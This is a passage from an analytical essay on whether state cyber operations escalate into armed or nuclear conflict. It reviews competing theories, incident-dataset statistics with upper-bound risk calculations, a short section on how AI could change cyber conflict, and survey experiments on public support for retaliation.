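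Defense One (2017) gives the example of American implants in Russian networks. Russia could regard them as preparation for an attack and take defensive steps that the United States would find threatening. *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations article on Buchanan's argument, suggests that the victim's reaction would depend partly on how far it trusts the intruder and how critical the network is. When a rival gets into nuclear command, trust is low and the network is critical.

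In Lindsay's scenario, a state might look inside a rival's nuclear command system only to check that the rival's deterrent works, which would normally be reassuring. But the rival would find an intruder using the same methods as a saboteur, and Lindsay notes that Stuxnet began as reconnaissance.

Carly Beckerman argues in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?* (2022) that no such dilemma exists. In her view, arms races need weapons that rivals can count, and analysts can count missiles and tanks but not exploits. Past attacks also reveal little about what a state could do next. Governments therefore have nothing specific to match, and she sees no path from mutual hacking to an unintended war. She describes American and Russian attempts to hack each other's power grids as normal behaviour between rivals.

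Beckerman's main case is Shamoon, malware that wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. Most observers blamed Iran, Saudi Arabia's regional rival. The Saudi authorities treated the attack as an internal problem, and the two governments showed restraint towards each other in public. As an exception to her argument, Beckerman allows that a leader who believes hackers are trying to bring down the government may react more strongly than one would expect from the damage.

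Beckerman makes a good case against the idea that cyber operations cause arms races. Her argument is less convincing as an answer to the nuclear worry, because Shamoon didn't interrupt oil production, let alone threaten Saudi Arabia's ability to defend itself. She finds secrecy reassuring because a state can't match an exploit it doesn't know about, but Gartzke and Lindsay find it dangerous because that state can go into a crisis believing that its nuclear forces are stronger than they are.

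They also disagree about attribution. Beckerman thinks it is a smaller problem than many people suppose, because states already know who their enemies are and can guess who is responsible. Such guesses are usually a sensible way to narrow the list of suspects, but they also led American officials to wrongly blame Iraq in 1998.

### How the shape of a network changes the risk

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* notes that research on cyber operations and nuclear weapons had not yet established which of the many possible routes to nuclear use are most likely. Schneider later proposed that much depends on how the network is built. She uses network theory, which treats a system as a set of points (nodes) and the links between them. A network with many small nodes and many links, like the internet, can lose a lot of nodes and keep working. One that depends on a few large hubs is cheaper and easier to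 control, but a single successful attack can cripple it.

Her table combines this with entanglement.

| | A few large hubs with few links | Many small nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

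If a separate nuclear network relies on a few hubs, an attacker can be fairly sure what it is hitting and that the damage will spread, which may tempt it to disable the network and strike first. If nuclear and conventional forces share a network with few hubs, an enemy may attack the hubs to win a conventional war and damage nuclear command without meaning to. An attack is less likely to cripple a shared network with many nodes, but Schneider expects accidents there because the network is too complicated for either side to predict every effect.

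Separating nuclear from conventional networks, one obvious remedy for Acton's mechanisms, would reduce the risk of hitting nuclear command by mistake. In the table, though, a separate network with only a few hubs would also be a clearer target for a deliberate first strike. A state could avoid both dangers with a separate network that had many nodes, but Schneider expects that to be the most expensive choice. The cheaper alternative is to defend the hubs better, which depends on the defence working.

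Real systems don't fit a single category. The United States now collects warning data from many sensors, so losing one matters less than it once did. But the data pass through a few large processing centres that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The country also deliberately keeps the number of national command posts small, partly to prevent a rogue officer from ordering a launch. Schneider considers these posts the hardest targets to hack and the most dangerous if someone succeeds.

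Schneider worries more about false data, which she considers both more likely and more dangerous than a hub going offline. If hackers altered a small part of what a processing centre reported, its operators might stop trusting the rest. During a nuclear alert, with little time to check, an officer might then launch by mistake. She classes this as accidental use, but it is close to inadvertent use, since the officer would have chosen to fire even if the government had not.

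Schneider's table is itself a set of hypotheses, though she complains that too much writing on the subject rests on "unfounded hypotheses". There is good evidence that networks with a few hubs fail differently from networks with many nodes. But she only infers that leaders or officers would respond with nuclear weapons, and she doesn't estimate how much more likely each outcome is. Testing the table against a real rivalry would require detailed knowledge of both sides' nuclear networks, which governments keep secret.

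## The case that restraint depends on circumstances

Almost everything known about how states respond to cyber operations comes from years when the major powers were not at war with each other. Healey and Jervis accept that states have shown restraint, and largely accept the explanations that Borghard and Lonergan and others give for it, but they doubt that the restraint would survive a much more dangerous period. They call their approach "situational cyber stability" because they think the same operation could reduce tensions in one situation and raise them in another.

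### Relief in calm periods, danger in a crisis

Healey and Jervis expect cyber operations to relieve pressure when relations are fairly calm, or when both sides badly want to limit a conflict. A leader who has to act can hack instead of bomb, as the United States did against Iran in 2019. Healey and Jervis describe three ways this could change.

Hacking could itself cause a crisis, which they call a "spark". As economies come to depend on networks, rivals compete over systems that neither can afford to lose, and one may go too far. A crisis over something else, such as territory, could also lead governments to "pull out the big guns" and use cyber weapons they had held back. The states they targeted would also be less willing to leave an attack unanswered.

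The last mechanism, the "escalation inversion", applies when war already looks likely. The qualities that make a cyber attack a mild option in peacetime then make it tempting as a first strike. It may kill nobody, so leaders can tell themselves that it falls short of starting a war. It also depends on surprise, because the defender may soon cut off the attacker's access. *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After* (Healey, 2022) gives the example of Russia expecting war with the United States on Saturday and so wanting to attack on Friday, which means that the United States may need to attack on Thursday if it reasons the same way.

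Healey and Jervis think the United States repeats a Cold War mistake when its officials boast of their offensive cyber capability while the country's own networks are weak. The US Air Force wanted to base its nuclear bombers close to the Soviet Union, where they would be threatening but also easy to destroy. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that this invited a surprise attack.

Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, doubts that a surprise cyber attack would achieve much. Hackers can't hold territory, and the victim would repair its systems and respond, perhaps with conventional force. That is a good reason to think such an attack wouldn't win a war, but a government might still try one. Japan's leaders attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 because they thought war was coming anyway and their chances would only get worse. The technical obstacles matter more here, because a government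 can't launch a surprise cyber attack without a way into its rival's important systems.

### Whether cyber conflict is getting worse

The spark mechanism is more plausible if cyber operations are becoming more aggressive. Healey and Jervis compare 1988, 1998, 2008 and 2018. The US military had no central cyber force in 1988. It had one of about 25 people in 1998, which grew to more than 900 by 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018. One shocking case in the 1980s involved German hackers who looked for information on American missile defences and passed it to the KGB. By 2018 Russia had twice cut off electricity in Ukraine and had disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics.

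Headcounts show what a state is preparing for rather than how aggressively it behaves, and incidents would have grown with the number of computers even if no government had become bolder. Healey and Jervis answer that states have used similar techniques more boldly over time. Chinese hackers broke into both main US presidential campaigns in 2008 and apparently only collected intelligence. In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails in much the same way and released them to influence the election. This comparison is better evidence than the headcounts, though the change may partly reflect a difference between China and Russia.

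Healey and Jervis also use a looser test of escalation than some other researchers. Martin Libicki, whose definition they adapt, requires one incident to be a response to another. Healey and Jervis drop that requirement and count a long trend towards more intense operations as escalation. By their test, cyber conflict has escalated for decades without leading to war.

### Dampeners, amplifiers and feedback

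Healey and Singh borrow the idea of feedback from control theory, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Negative feedback pushes a system back towards where it started, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. Positive feedback pushes it further away, as when a small turn of the wheel sends a car sliding across ice. They call the factors that produce negative feedback dampeners and those that produce positive feedback amplifiers.

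Several of their dampeners come from the case for restraint, including fear of retaliation, the limits rivals learn through repeated contact, and the long preparation that the most impressive attacks need. They add that good defence can work even against advanced attackers, though few organisations have the staff and technology for it.

The spread of military cyber commands can amplify a conflict. Dozens of countries have created one, and each command has a reason to conduct operations to justify its budget, which gives rivals a reason to expand their own. Shared software is another amplifier, because thousands of organisations may have the same flaw and malware aimed at one can damage many others. Secrecy can also amplify a conflict, because an attack that looks unprovoked may be a proportional reply to an operation that only a few officials know about. Healey and Jervis guess that a few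 dozen people in the US government know everything the country is doing to a particular adversary and what that adversary is doing in return.

The Lonergans count secrecy as a reason for restraint, since it lets leaders ignore an attack without embarrassment. But secrecy could plausibly either dampen or amplify escalation, so a list of dampeners and amplifiers can't show which are stronger. Healey and Singh suggest measuring what engineers call gain, the size of a system's response relative to what triggered it.

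Suppose two states trade cyber attacks and each reply does 80 percent as much harm as the attack before it. The tenth reply then does about a tenth as much harm as the original attack. If each reply instead does 20 percent more harm than the attack before it, the tenth does about six times as much harm as the original. This second pattern can produce a large conflict even if neither state wants one. The percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much harm changes from one reply to the next in a real rivalry.

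Healey and Singh would also measure lag, the time between an act and the response to it. They think long lags make escalation more likely, because a government may not connect an attack with something it did months earlier. Borghard and Lonergan expect delays to make escalation less likely, because tempers have time to cool. Delay probably helps if both sides know what the dispute is about, but does harm if one side has forgotten the original act or never knew about it.

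Healey and Singh interpret the record as showing positive feedback within cyberspace, where operations have become more intense, and negative feedback at the boundary with armed conflict, which no exchange between states has crossed. They say there is little way to know whether that boundary will hold.

Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, suspect that restraint has held because the great powers have avoided fighting each other in any form. They compare cyber operations to colonial competition before 1914, which many observers have described as a safety valve for the European powers. If colonial competition did serve that purpose, it did so for about three decades before failing in 1914.

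Healey and Snyder also distinguish between rivals who want to do well in a limited competition and rivals who want to dominate it. In a limited competition, each side may hold back simply because escalation would do it more harm than good. When one side seeks dominance, as they think American strategy increasingly does, the other has to submit or take greater risks. Such contests don't always end in war. In their example of the Fashoda crisis of 1898, Britain made France back down without one.

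### How AI could change the conditions

AI could change the circumstances even if relations between the powers stayed the same. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn collected eighteen arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, added 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict compiled by Healey, Jervis and a colleague, and considered how AI might affect each. Lohn calls the assessments preliminary, and they are based on reasoning rather than measurement.

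His simplest argument is that if AI lets states and other groups carry out many more operations, the chance that at least one causes escalation can rise even if each is less likely to do so. Using the earlier illustrative figure of a one-in-a-thousand chance of war per operation, twenty operations a year would carry a yearly risk of about 2 percent. If AI halved the risk of each operation but increased the number to 200, the yearly risk would be nearly 10 percent.

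Speed would weaken one of Borghard and Lonergan's obstacles, since an attack that took days rather than months to prepare could be ready for the start of an invasion. Lohn points out that speed could also remove a source of danger, because a government confident of getting into a network whenever it needed to would have less reason to plant malware there in peacetime, or to use its access before losing it. But if AI mainly helped defenders find and fix flaws, attackers would be under more pressure to use the flaws they already knew about.

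Governments might also let AI systems decide what to attack and when. Lohn thinks they could do this before the systems are reliable enough, either because they fear that a rival already has or because there are too many operations for people to supervise. He judged in 2025 that AI was poor at predicting how people would react, especially people from a culture missing from its training data. Newer systems may be better, but even one that predicts reactions well on average could seriously misjudge how a government would react in an unfamiliar crisis.

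AI might make some intrusions easier to interpret. A defender that captured an AI agent in its network could test whether the agent would ever do damage. This would help with Acton's worry that a state might mistake spying for sabotage, but Lohn notes that the intruder could often update the agent with more aggressive instructions.

Lohn also gives a reason to expect less escalation into armed conflict. If AI makes cyber attacks easier, a government that wants to retaliate is more likely to have a cyber option and less likely to use missiles. This is the pressure-release argument again, and it is reasonable for attacks that a government is willing to answer with cyber attacks. But easier retaliation would also mean more attacks, with shorter pauses between them.

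### Could this view be wrong?

A view that expects calm in some circumstances and escalation in others can seem to fit any outcome. Its supporters can say that a cyber exchange relieved pressure if it stayed limited, or was a case of the inversion if it led to war. The condition that both sides "strongly want to limit conflict" makes the view even harder to test, because the easiest way to tell what they wanted is to look at how the exchange ended.

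Healey's forecast about Ukraine has the same difficulty. In March 2022 he put the chance of cyber conflict escalating into a war between Russia and NATO at less than 10 percent. No such war followed, which fits his forecast but equally fits Lonergan's argument that cyber operations seldom escalate. Healey and Snyder complain that US Cyber Command has never said what would show that its strategy of persistent engagement had failed. It is fair to ask them what would show that their own view, that restraint depends on circumstances, is wrong.

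Researchers can test this view if they decide what counts as an acute crisis before they look at how each crisis ended. Fischerkeller, in his Atlantic Council essay, uses a common definition in which something of strategic importance is at stake, war has become more likely, and leaders feel short of time.

Suppose a state's hackers shut down a rival's largest port for a day, once in a calm year and once in a crisis of this kind. Healey and Jervis's argument implies a much harsher response in the crisis. Borghard and Lonergan would expect less difference, since the damage and the technical obstacles to a cyber reply are the same in both cases, although they concede that high stakes matter. Acton and the others who stress the nuclear danger would first ask whether the port's network had any connection to nuclear forces.

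Healey and Jervis's argument also implies that large cyber attacks will come just before or at the start of a war, when a government has given up on avoiding war. And it implies that restraint between the same two states will weaken as their relations worsen, even if their tools and targets don't change. If major cyber powers suffered serious cyber attacks during several acute crises and responded as mildly as they do in calm years, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

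### Where the three positions part

The three positions differ on whether the record of past incidents is representative. Fischerkeller cites a study that found a crisis in only 23 percent of the military disputes it examined between states. He found no crises among the cyber disputes in an early version of Valeriano and Jensen's dataset. He adds that two nuclear-armed peers have never used cyber operations against each other in a militarized crisis. If he is right, the record supports the Lonergans' account of everyday competition but provides almost no direct evidence about the situations that worry Healey and Jervis. Gartzke and Lindsay have another reason for doubt, since the secret exploits they fear would not appear in any public record.

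Researchers also disagree about whether people's choices in wargames and surveys match the historical record. Erica Lonergan said in an exchange published by the Atlantic Council that wargames and surveys, like statistics and case studies, offer little support for the idea that cyber operations cause escalation. Fischerkeller points to wargames in which players avoided cyber attacks because they thought such attacks were escalatory. A survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after a physical attack that did the same damage. That suggests restraint, but Healey and Jervis find it worrying because an enemy who expects a mild response has more reason to attack.

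The remaining dispute is whether high stakes reverse restraint. The Lonergans think the stakes can weaken it, especially once a war has begun, but expect the limits of cyber weapons to still matter. Acton thinks the danger depends most on which system the intruder is in. Healey and Jervis think an attack on almost any important system could be dangerous in a bad enough crisis. In a volume edited by Chesney, Shires and Smeets, Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham compared how Chinese and American leaders think about cyber conflict and how their forces prepare for it. They concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed", which is a much weaker claim than that escalation is likely.

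## What incident datasets show and what they miss

Most of the numbers used to argue that states respond to cyber operations with restraint come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID), which Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and colleagues have been building since 2010. Their usefulness for judging a future crisis depends on which operations the researchers could find out about and what they counted as a response.

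### How researchers turn hacking into data

DCID covers only dyads (pairs of states) that are rivals. Valeriano and Maness (2018) explain in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* that, because their resources were limited, they concentrated on states with a recent history of hostility, which should be the most likely to use cyber operations against each other. They took their list of rivals from two older datasets on international rivalry.

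The dataset includes only operations that a government carried out or approved. The target can be a government body or a private organisation that matters to the state, such as a power company, a defence contractor, a major news organisation or a "critical corporation". Theft from an AI developer would therefore count only if the dataset's coders considered the company critical.

The researchers need at least two sources that confidently attribute an operation to a state, such as intelligence reports or security companies' forensic reports. They wait at least a year before coding a given year's events, because working out who was responsible can take months. They record each operation's type, method, target and severity. Three other coders checked the results independently, and fifteen military officers reviewed the more subjective judgements in version 1.1.

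These rules exclude many cases that other datasets accept. Valeriano and Maness criticize the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker for mixing suspected state operations with verified ones, and they calculated that its compilers were unsure of the culprit in 74 percent of cases. A strict rule prevents false accusations, but it also leaves out operations whose perpetrators concealed their identity well.

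The totals therefore vary widely. Heidelberg University's *Heidelberg Cyber Conflict Dataset (HD-CY.CON)* has 1,265 incidents for 2000 to 2019, and EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* has 3,416 for 2000 to 2024. Both include incidents by hackers who don't work for a state. DCID has 272 operations in version 1.5 and 433 in version 2.0, although *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) gives 429 for version 2.0.

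Espionage makes up 54 percent of version 1.5. According to the Modern War Institute, version 2.0 is 61 percent espionage, 28 percent disruption and 10.7 percent degradation.

It is less clear whether operations have become more serious. Between the two versions, the number of operations at level four on the ten-point severity scale more than doubled to 115, and their share rose from about a fifth to more than a quarter. In *The Dynamics of Restraint*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Herrmann (2023) uses version 2.0 to argue that restraint weakened between 2012 and 2020. Some of the rise in level-four operations may come from better searching, since the team used new methods to find incidents for version 2.0. But the shift towards level four fits Healey and Singh's view that operations have become more intense without leading to armed conflict.

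### How often targets hit back, and how hard

The published retaliation figures, in Valeriano and Jensen's Cato Institute paper, come from version 1.5 of the dataset and record the most severe cyber response each victim made within a year. Victims responded to about a third of operations overall. They responded to 28 percent of espionage operations, 34 percent of disruption operations and 49 percent of degradation operations, though the last figure rests on only 35 operations.

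The counts in the paper's appendix support Valeriano and Jensen's claim that responses tend to match the original operation in severity, but only partly support the claim that responses rarely exceed it.

| Severity of original operation | Operations | No cyber response | Milder response | Equal response | More severe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 59 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
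| 3 | 101 | 79 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 52 | 30 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 272 | 184 | 19 | 39 | 30 |

Of the 88 responses in the appendix (the paper's text gives 89), 39 matched the severity of the original operation and 30 were more severe. Pairing the same responses and operations at random would give about 25 matches and 35 more severe responses, so states do seem to have aimed for roughly equal replies. Still, about a third of the responses were more severe than the original operation, so "rarely" is fair only as a share of all operations, 11 percent of which drew a more severe response.

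Most of the increases started near the bottom of the scale, where there is plenty of room for a harsher reply. Eighteen followed operations at level two. None of the six replies to operations at levels five and six was harsher than the operation it answered, but only one reply in the whole dataset reached level six, so there was little chance of finding a harsher one. No reply reached level seven, where the scale begins to imply sustained national damage and deaths.

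Espionage drew fewer replies than other operations, but 22 of those 41 replies scored four or higher, compared with 7 of 30 after disruption. American policy probably explains much of this. Valeriano and Jensen link 25 of the 35 replies at that level to the United States, which tended to watch Russian and Chinese hackers for a time and then strike back at them.

Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge in a note that states may have responded in other ways to some of the 184 operations that drew no cyber response. The retaliation figures therefore can't show how often hacking leads to military force.

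### Relations after an incident

Researchers can look for wider effects by measuring how two governments treat each other before and after an incident. In a post for the politics blog Duck of Minerva, Maness and Valeriano describe scoring relations between rivals every week from 2001 to 2011, covering everything from minor diplomatic exchanges to invasions. They expected incidents to make relations more hostile.

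Maness and Valeriano mostly found no statistically significant effect on relations between states. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with junk traffic and do little lasting harm, were the only method that worsened relations. Maness and Valeriano suggest that these attacks frighten people out of proportion to the damage. Visibility may also matter, since the public notices when a bank's website goes down but may never hear about an intruder copying files. Relations also worsened when the attacker was trying to change the victim's behaviour, and when the rivals were neighbours, many of whom had territorial disputes.

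After Chinese operations against the United States, relations improved. Maness and Valeriano attribute this to an American policy of responding through diplomacy. Their explanation is plausible for those years, when Washington avoided publicly blaming the Chinese state, but the two governments had many other reasons to talk. Finding no significant effect also doesn't prove there was none, especially with so few serious incidents to compare.

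The Lonergans combined several incident datasets to look for escalation between rivals, then traced four American rivalries in detail. *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* concludes that the United States was more willing to use cyber operations against Iran and North Korea than against stronger rivals, but that none of this activity "could reasonably be characterized as escalatory". Tracing a rivalry step by step picks up the diplomatic protests, indictments and economic measures that a count of cyber responses omits. But all four cases involve the world's strongest military power, which gives its rivals an unusually good reason to hold back.

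### Hacking and fighting in the same conflict

In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) studied wars in which hackers and soldiers were active at the same time. For Ukraine, they collected 1,841 cyber attacks, most of them minor, and 26,289 military actions by government and pro-rebel forces from August 2013 to February 2016. For Syria, they collected 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016. They excluded pure propaganda and kept only events reported by more than one source.

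Kostyuk and Zhukov reasoned that an enemy's violence should fall after a burst of cyber attacks if the attacks coerced the enemy, and rise if they provoked it. They found little or no effect in either direction. The hackers also struggled to respond to battlefield events, and each group seemed to work in its own "bubble". Kostyuk and Zhukov also interviewed 14 participants and experts on the Ukrainian campaign.

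This is good evidence that minor cyber attacks don't make an existing war noticeably more violent. We can't infer much from it about whether a cyber attack could start a war, because the two sides were already fighting. It also covers few severe attacks. Kostyuk and Zhukov compare the state of cyber operations to air power in the First World War, when armies used aircraft for reconnaissance but had not learned to use them to decide battles.

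Coordination between hackers and armed forces may have improved since. *Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics* (Clipea, 2026) cites a study in which Duguin and Pavlova counted 1,998 cyber attacks and operations connected with the war in Ukraine by May 2023 and concluded that hackers were timing operations around military offensives. Better coordination would make cyber operations more useful in war, but it isn't escalation in response to hacking, because an army that disables a network and then bombs the same city may be carrying out a single plan.

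Work on peacetime rivals is similarly hard to interpret. *The Battlefield and the Wire* (Baronchelli and Ricciuti, 2025) combined DCID version 1.5 with news-based records of physical conflict between the same 70 pairs of rivals from 2000 to 2014. It mapped cyber operations and physical conflict as separate networks, linking two states in each if at least one incident of that kind had occurred between them. States used cyber operations less often than physical force, and the two rarely went together.

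About 60 percent of the links in the cyber network ran in both directions, compared with 80 percent in the physical one. Baronchelli and Ricciuti take this to mean that a state under attack usually responds, but their method can't establish that. If India hacked Pakistan in 2003 and Pakistan hacked India in 2013, the link would run both ways even if the operations were unrelated. The 60 percent figure is therefore compatible with Valeriano and Jensen's finding that only a third of operations drew a cyber response within a year.

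The rarity of combined cyber and military operations isn't strong evidence that states fear escalation, either. Baronchelli and Ricciuti cite a study by Katagiri that compared five explanations for why most cyber attacks don't coincide with military action. The most convincing were the division of labour between government agencies and the technical difficulty of combining the two, while fear of starting a larger war was less convincing.

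Clipea compared 2,250 politically motivated cyber incidents with about 1.5 million conflict events, including protests, from January 2020 to April 2025. Worldwide, months with more cyber incidents tended to have more conflict events, with a correlation of 0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1. Battles, violence against civilians and remote attacks such as air strikes rose and fell with cyber incidents to some degree, while protests did not.

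Clipea warns that the correlation may arise only because cyber operations and violence both increased over time, and the country figures suggest that it does. Among countries targeted by cyber operations, the correlation was 0.04 for Ukraine, 0.01 for Russia and −0.21 for the United States. If hacking regularly led to violence in the targeted country, or violence led to hacking, we would expect a stronger correlation in Ukraine. Clipea also counted violence inside each country, whoever committed it, so the comparison can't show whether a hacked state used force against the state that hacked it.

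### How much a clean record can prove

Estimating how often hacking leads to force requires counting military responses as well as incidents. The usual count of zero responses comes from the Lonergans and others who have read through the cases. It excludes the strikes on Hamas and Islamic State because neither is a rival state. The count still involves some judgement, because rivals such as Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, and a state can have several motives for a missile strike.

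The limit of 0.7 percent per incident mentioned earlier assumes that the figure of zero is right. It comes from a simple formula that also works for smaller groups of incidents. If each incident independently has the same chance p of leading to force, the chance that none of n incidents does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the largest risk still reasonably compatible with the record. The answer is close to 3/n, which slightly overstates the limit for small samples.

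| Incidents with no known military response | Number | Highest risk per incident compatible with the record (95 percent bound) |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents in version 2.0 | 433 | About 0.7 percent |
| Degradation in version 2.0 | About 46 | About 7 percent |
| Degradation in version 1.5 | 35 | About 9 percent |
| Severity five or six in version 1.5 | 15 | About 20 percent |
| Publicly known attacks on nuclear command systems | 0 | No bound |

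These are upper limits, not estimates. A risk of zero fits the record even better, and the limited damage and technical difficulty of cyber operations give reason to think the true risk for ordinary operations is well below the limit. But the record is much less reassuring about more serious operations. For attacks on nuclear command systems, it is compatible with any level of risk, so any argument that the risk is low has to rest on other evidence.

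At a risk of 0.2 percent per incident, well within the limit for the whole dataset, 500 incidents would bring a 63 percent chance of at least one escalation to force:

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each incident had a 1 in 500 chance of leading to the use of force, there would still be a 42 percent chance that none of 433 incidents did. The existing record therefore can't exclude a risk of this size. At the average rate in version 2.0 of the dataset, rival states would take about 24 years to reach 500 incidents.

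The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, which is doubtful because many belong to the same campaign or involve the same two governments. If the relationship between two governments determines whether a hack leads to force, it is more accurate to count each rival pair as one observation than to count each incident separately. With Baronchelli and Ricciuti's 70 pairs, the upper limit would be about 4 percent per pair over the whole period. If incidents in the same crisis tend to escalate together, the chance of at least one escalation in 500 incidents would be lower than 63 percent for the same average risk, but escalations would come in clusters.

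The 0.7 percent limit also assumes that the dataset is complete. If researchers missed hundreds of harmless intrusions, the risk per intrusion is lower than the table suggests. If they missed a case that led to force, the count of zero is wrong. Even a reasonable change in the definition of an incident can greatly change the limit. If none of EuRepoC's 3,416 incidents had led to force, the limit would fall to 0.09 percent without any new evidence about how governments behave.

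### What may be missing from the record

Critics can reasonably object that hacking and retaliation are often secret, so datasets may miss them. Valeriano and Maness reply that attackers reveal themselves by entering other people's networks, that officials leak, and that security companies publish what they find to advertise their skills. They accept the comparison with an iceberg, most of which is hidden, but argue that it eventually "flips over" and gives researchers a representative sample of what was hidden.

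That is a fair description of malware that many companies encounter. It is less convincing for an intrusion into a military network, where the victim may be the only one who knows and has strong reasons to keep it secret. Such intrusions could stay hidden for decades, while website attacks become public within hours, so waiting longer wouldn't necessarily make the sample representative.

The claim that hacking hasn't led to open interstate force is safer than the claim that victims usually don't retaliate, because the datasets may miss secret cyber retaliation. If victims had secretly hit back after 50 of the 184 operations listed without a cyber response, the retaliation rate would rise from about a third to just over half. Air strikes on another state are much harder to hide. Researchers have probably not missed a war, although a government might conceal its reason for a strike.

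The datasets may also miss American operations, because much of the public evidence comes from governments and companies that investigate attacks on Western networks. The DCID team says that version 2.0 contains more American operations than other collections, and that researchers found them in public sources, as they did other countries' operations. Several of the researchers work for US military institutions, and US Army Cyber Command collaborated on the update. The team acknowledges that it can't remove the resulting bias.

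This would distort the sequence of events as well as the totals. If the United States secretly disabled a Chinese server in March and China attacked an American company in May, the dataset would show only the Chinese attack, which would look unprovoked. A record that included more American operations might show more retaliation, and possibly more cases of repeated retaliation by both sides, but it would be unlikely to reveal a hidden war.

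A harder problem is that attackers choose their targets. For example, governments might have 1,000 possible operations, 900 with a 0.1 percent chance of provoking force and 100 with a 20 percent chance. If they can tell the two groups apart, they will avoid the dangerous ones, and the record will show a risk of about 0.1 percent, even though the average for all 1,000 would be about 2 percent. A low rate in the data could therefore mean that victims are restrained or that attackers avoid operations likely to provoke force.

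One reply is that attackers' caution is itself a form of restraint, so escalation will stay rare as long as governments know which targets are too dangerous to attack. But Acton fears they may misjudge targets where nuclear and conventional forces share systems. The record of operations that governments correctly judged to be safe can't show what would follow such a mistake.

Valeriano and Maness acknowledge that they have coded only some of the possible cases, but they chose rivals, who should be more likely than other states to overreact. They also cite Pytlak and Mitchell, who found that the presence of nuclear weapons predicted cyber conflict between rivals better than the intensity of the rivalry did. Nuclear-armed states evidently do hack their rivals, but hacking a nuclear-armed state's oil company is very different from hacking its missile command.

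The one-year limit on responses can cause the dataset to miss real replies and to count coincidences as replies. A government might need more than a year to identify the attacker and prepare a reply. But if a state carries out an average of three unrelated operations a year against a rival, at random times, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will fall in the year after any given attack by that rival. In a busy rivalry such as the one between the United States and China, extending the limit to three years would catch some slow replies and many more coincidences.

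### What would settle the matter

Researchers could improve the existing data with fairly little work by recording every kind of response to each incident, including sanctions, military alerts and force, along with the evidence that the incident caused it. They could also publish results for several periods after an incident. If a state hacked its rival more in the weeks after being attacked and then returned to its normal rate, that would be much better evidence of retaliation than a count over twelve months.

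Waiting for more incidents would take too long, and conditions would change many times in the meantime. To show with the same 95 percent confidence that fewer than one incident in a thousand leads to force, researchers would need about 3,000 incidents, with none leading to force. At the average rate in version 2.0, that would take around 145 years. To bring the limit for degradation below 1 percent, they would need about 300 degradation operations, which would take nearly as long.

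The most useful evidence is probably in government archives. Records of what leaders considered after a serious intrusion would show whether they came close to using force, which a dataset of outcomes can't. Researchers would also need records of intrusions that never became public, especially those into military warning and command systems, and of plans that officials rejected as too dangerous. Ideally, they would have records from both sides, to compare what the intruder intended with what the victim believed. They would learn more about the danger of intrusions into nuclear command networks from a few well-documented discoveries of one than from several hundred more cases of ordinary spying.

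## What people choose in survey experiments

Government archives may stay closed for decades. In the meantime, researchers can describe an invented attack to people and ask how their country should respond.

### The same damage by different means

Most later researchers in this field cite an experiment that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online labour market, each read about one attack on US infrastructure, according to the pair's earlier account for the political science site Good Authority. In *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, Schneider lists nine versions of the attack, all involving a power plant. The attacker used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and the result was economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout.

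An air strike usually does more damage than a hack, so a milder response to a hack might only reflect the smaller damage. Kreps and Schneider paired each means of attack with each kind of damage, so they could compare how people responded to the same damage from different weapons. In scenarios where the attack killed thousands, 42 percent supported responding with air strikes to a cyber attack, 55 percent to a conventional attack and 62 percent to a nuclear one. If only the damage mattered, these figures would be about equal.

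Kreps and Schneider's result supports the idea of a "firebreak", a boundary between kinds of weapon that a conflict tends not to cross, so that a fight that starts with hacking continues with hacking. The term comes from the strips of cleared land that stop forest fires. The firebreak in their results is weak, since two in five respondents still wanted air strikes. The 13-point difference between cyber and conventional attacks is also uncertain. If the respondents were evenly divided, only about 120 read each version, which gives the difference a margin of error of about 12 points.

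Kreps and Schneider suggest several explanations. No cyber attack had killed thousands of people, so respondents may have struggled to imagine one. It is harder to tell who carried out a cyber attack than who launched an air strike. Deaths from a failed water supply would come days later, without the explosions that make an attack frightening. If the firebreak depends on unfamiliarity, it might not survive the first cyber attack with mass casualties.

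### Whether cyber options calm a crisis

Jensen and Valeriano tested the claim that governments are less likely to escalate if they can respond by hacking. Their survey for the Atlantic Council described a territorial dispute between two imaginary nuclear-armed rivals, Green and Purple, after a series of recent crises. Only some respondents read that the crisis involved a cyber incident, and separately, only some could choose cyber responses.

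Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries, at 5.5 percent in Israel, 9.9 percent in the United States and 15.8 percent in Russia. Russians were also the most likely to choose de-escalation, at 51 percent, so they were more divided than Israelis or Americans.

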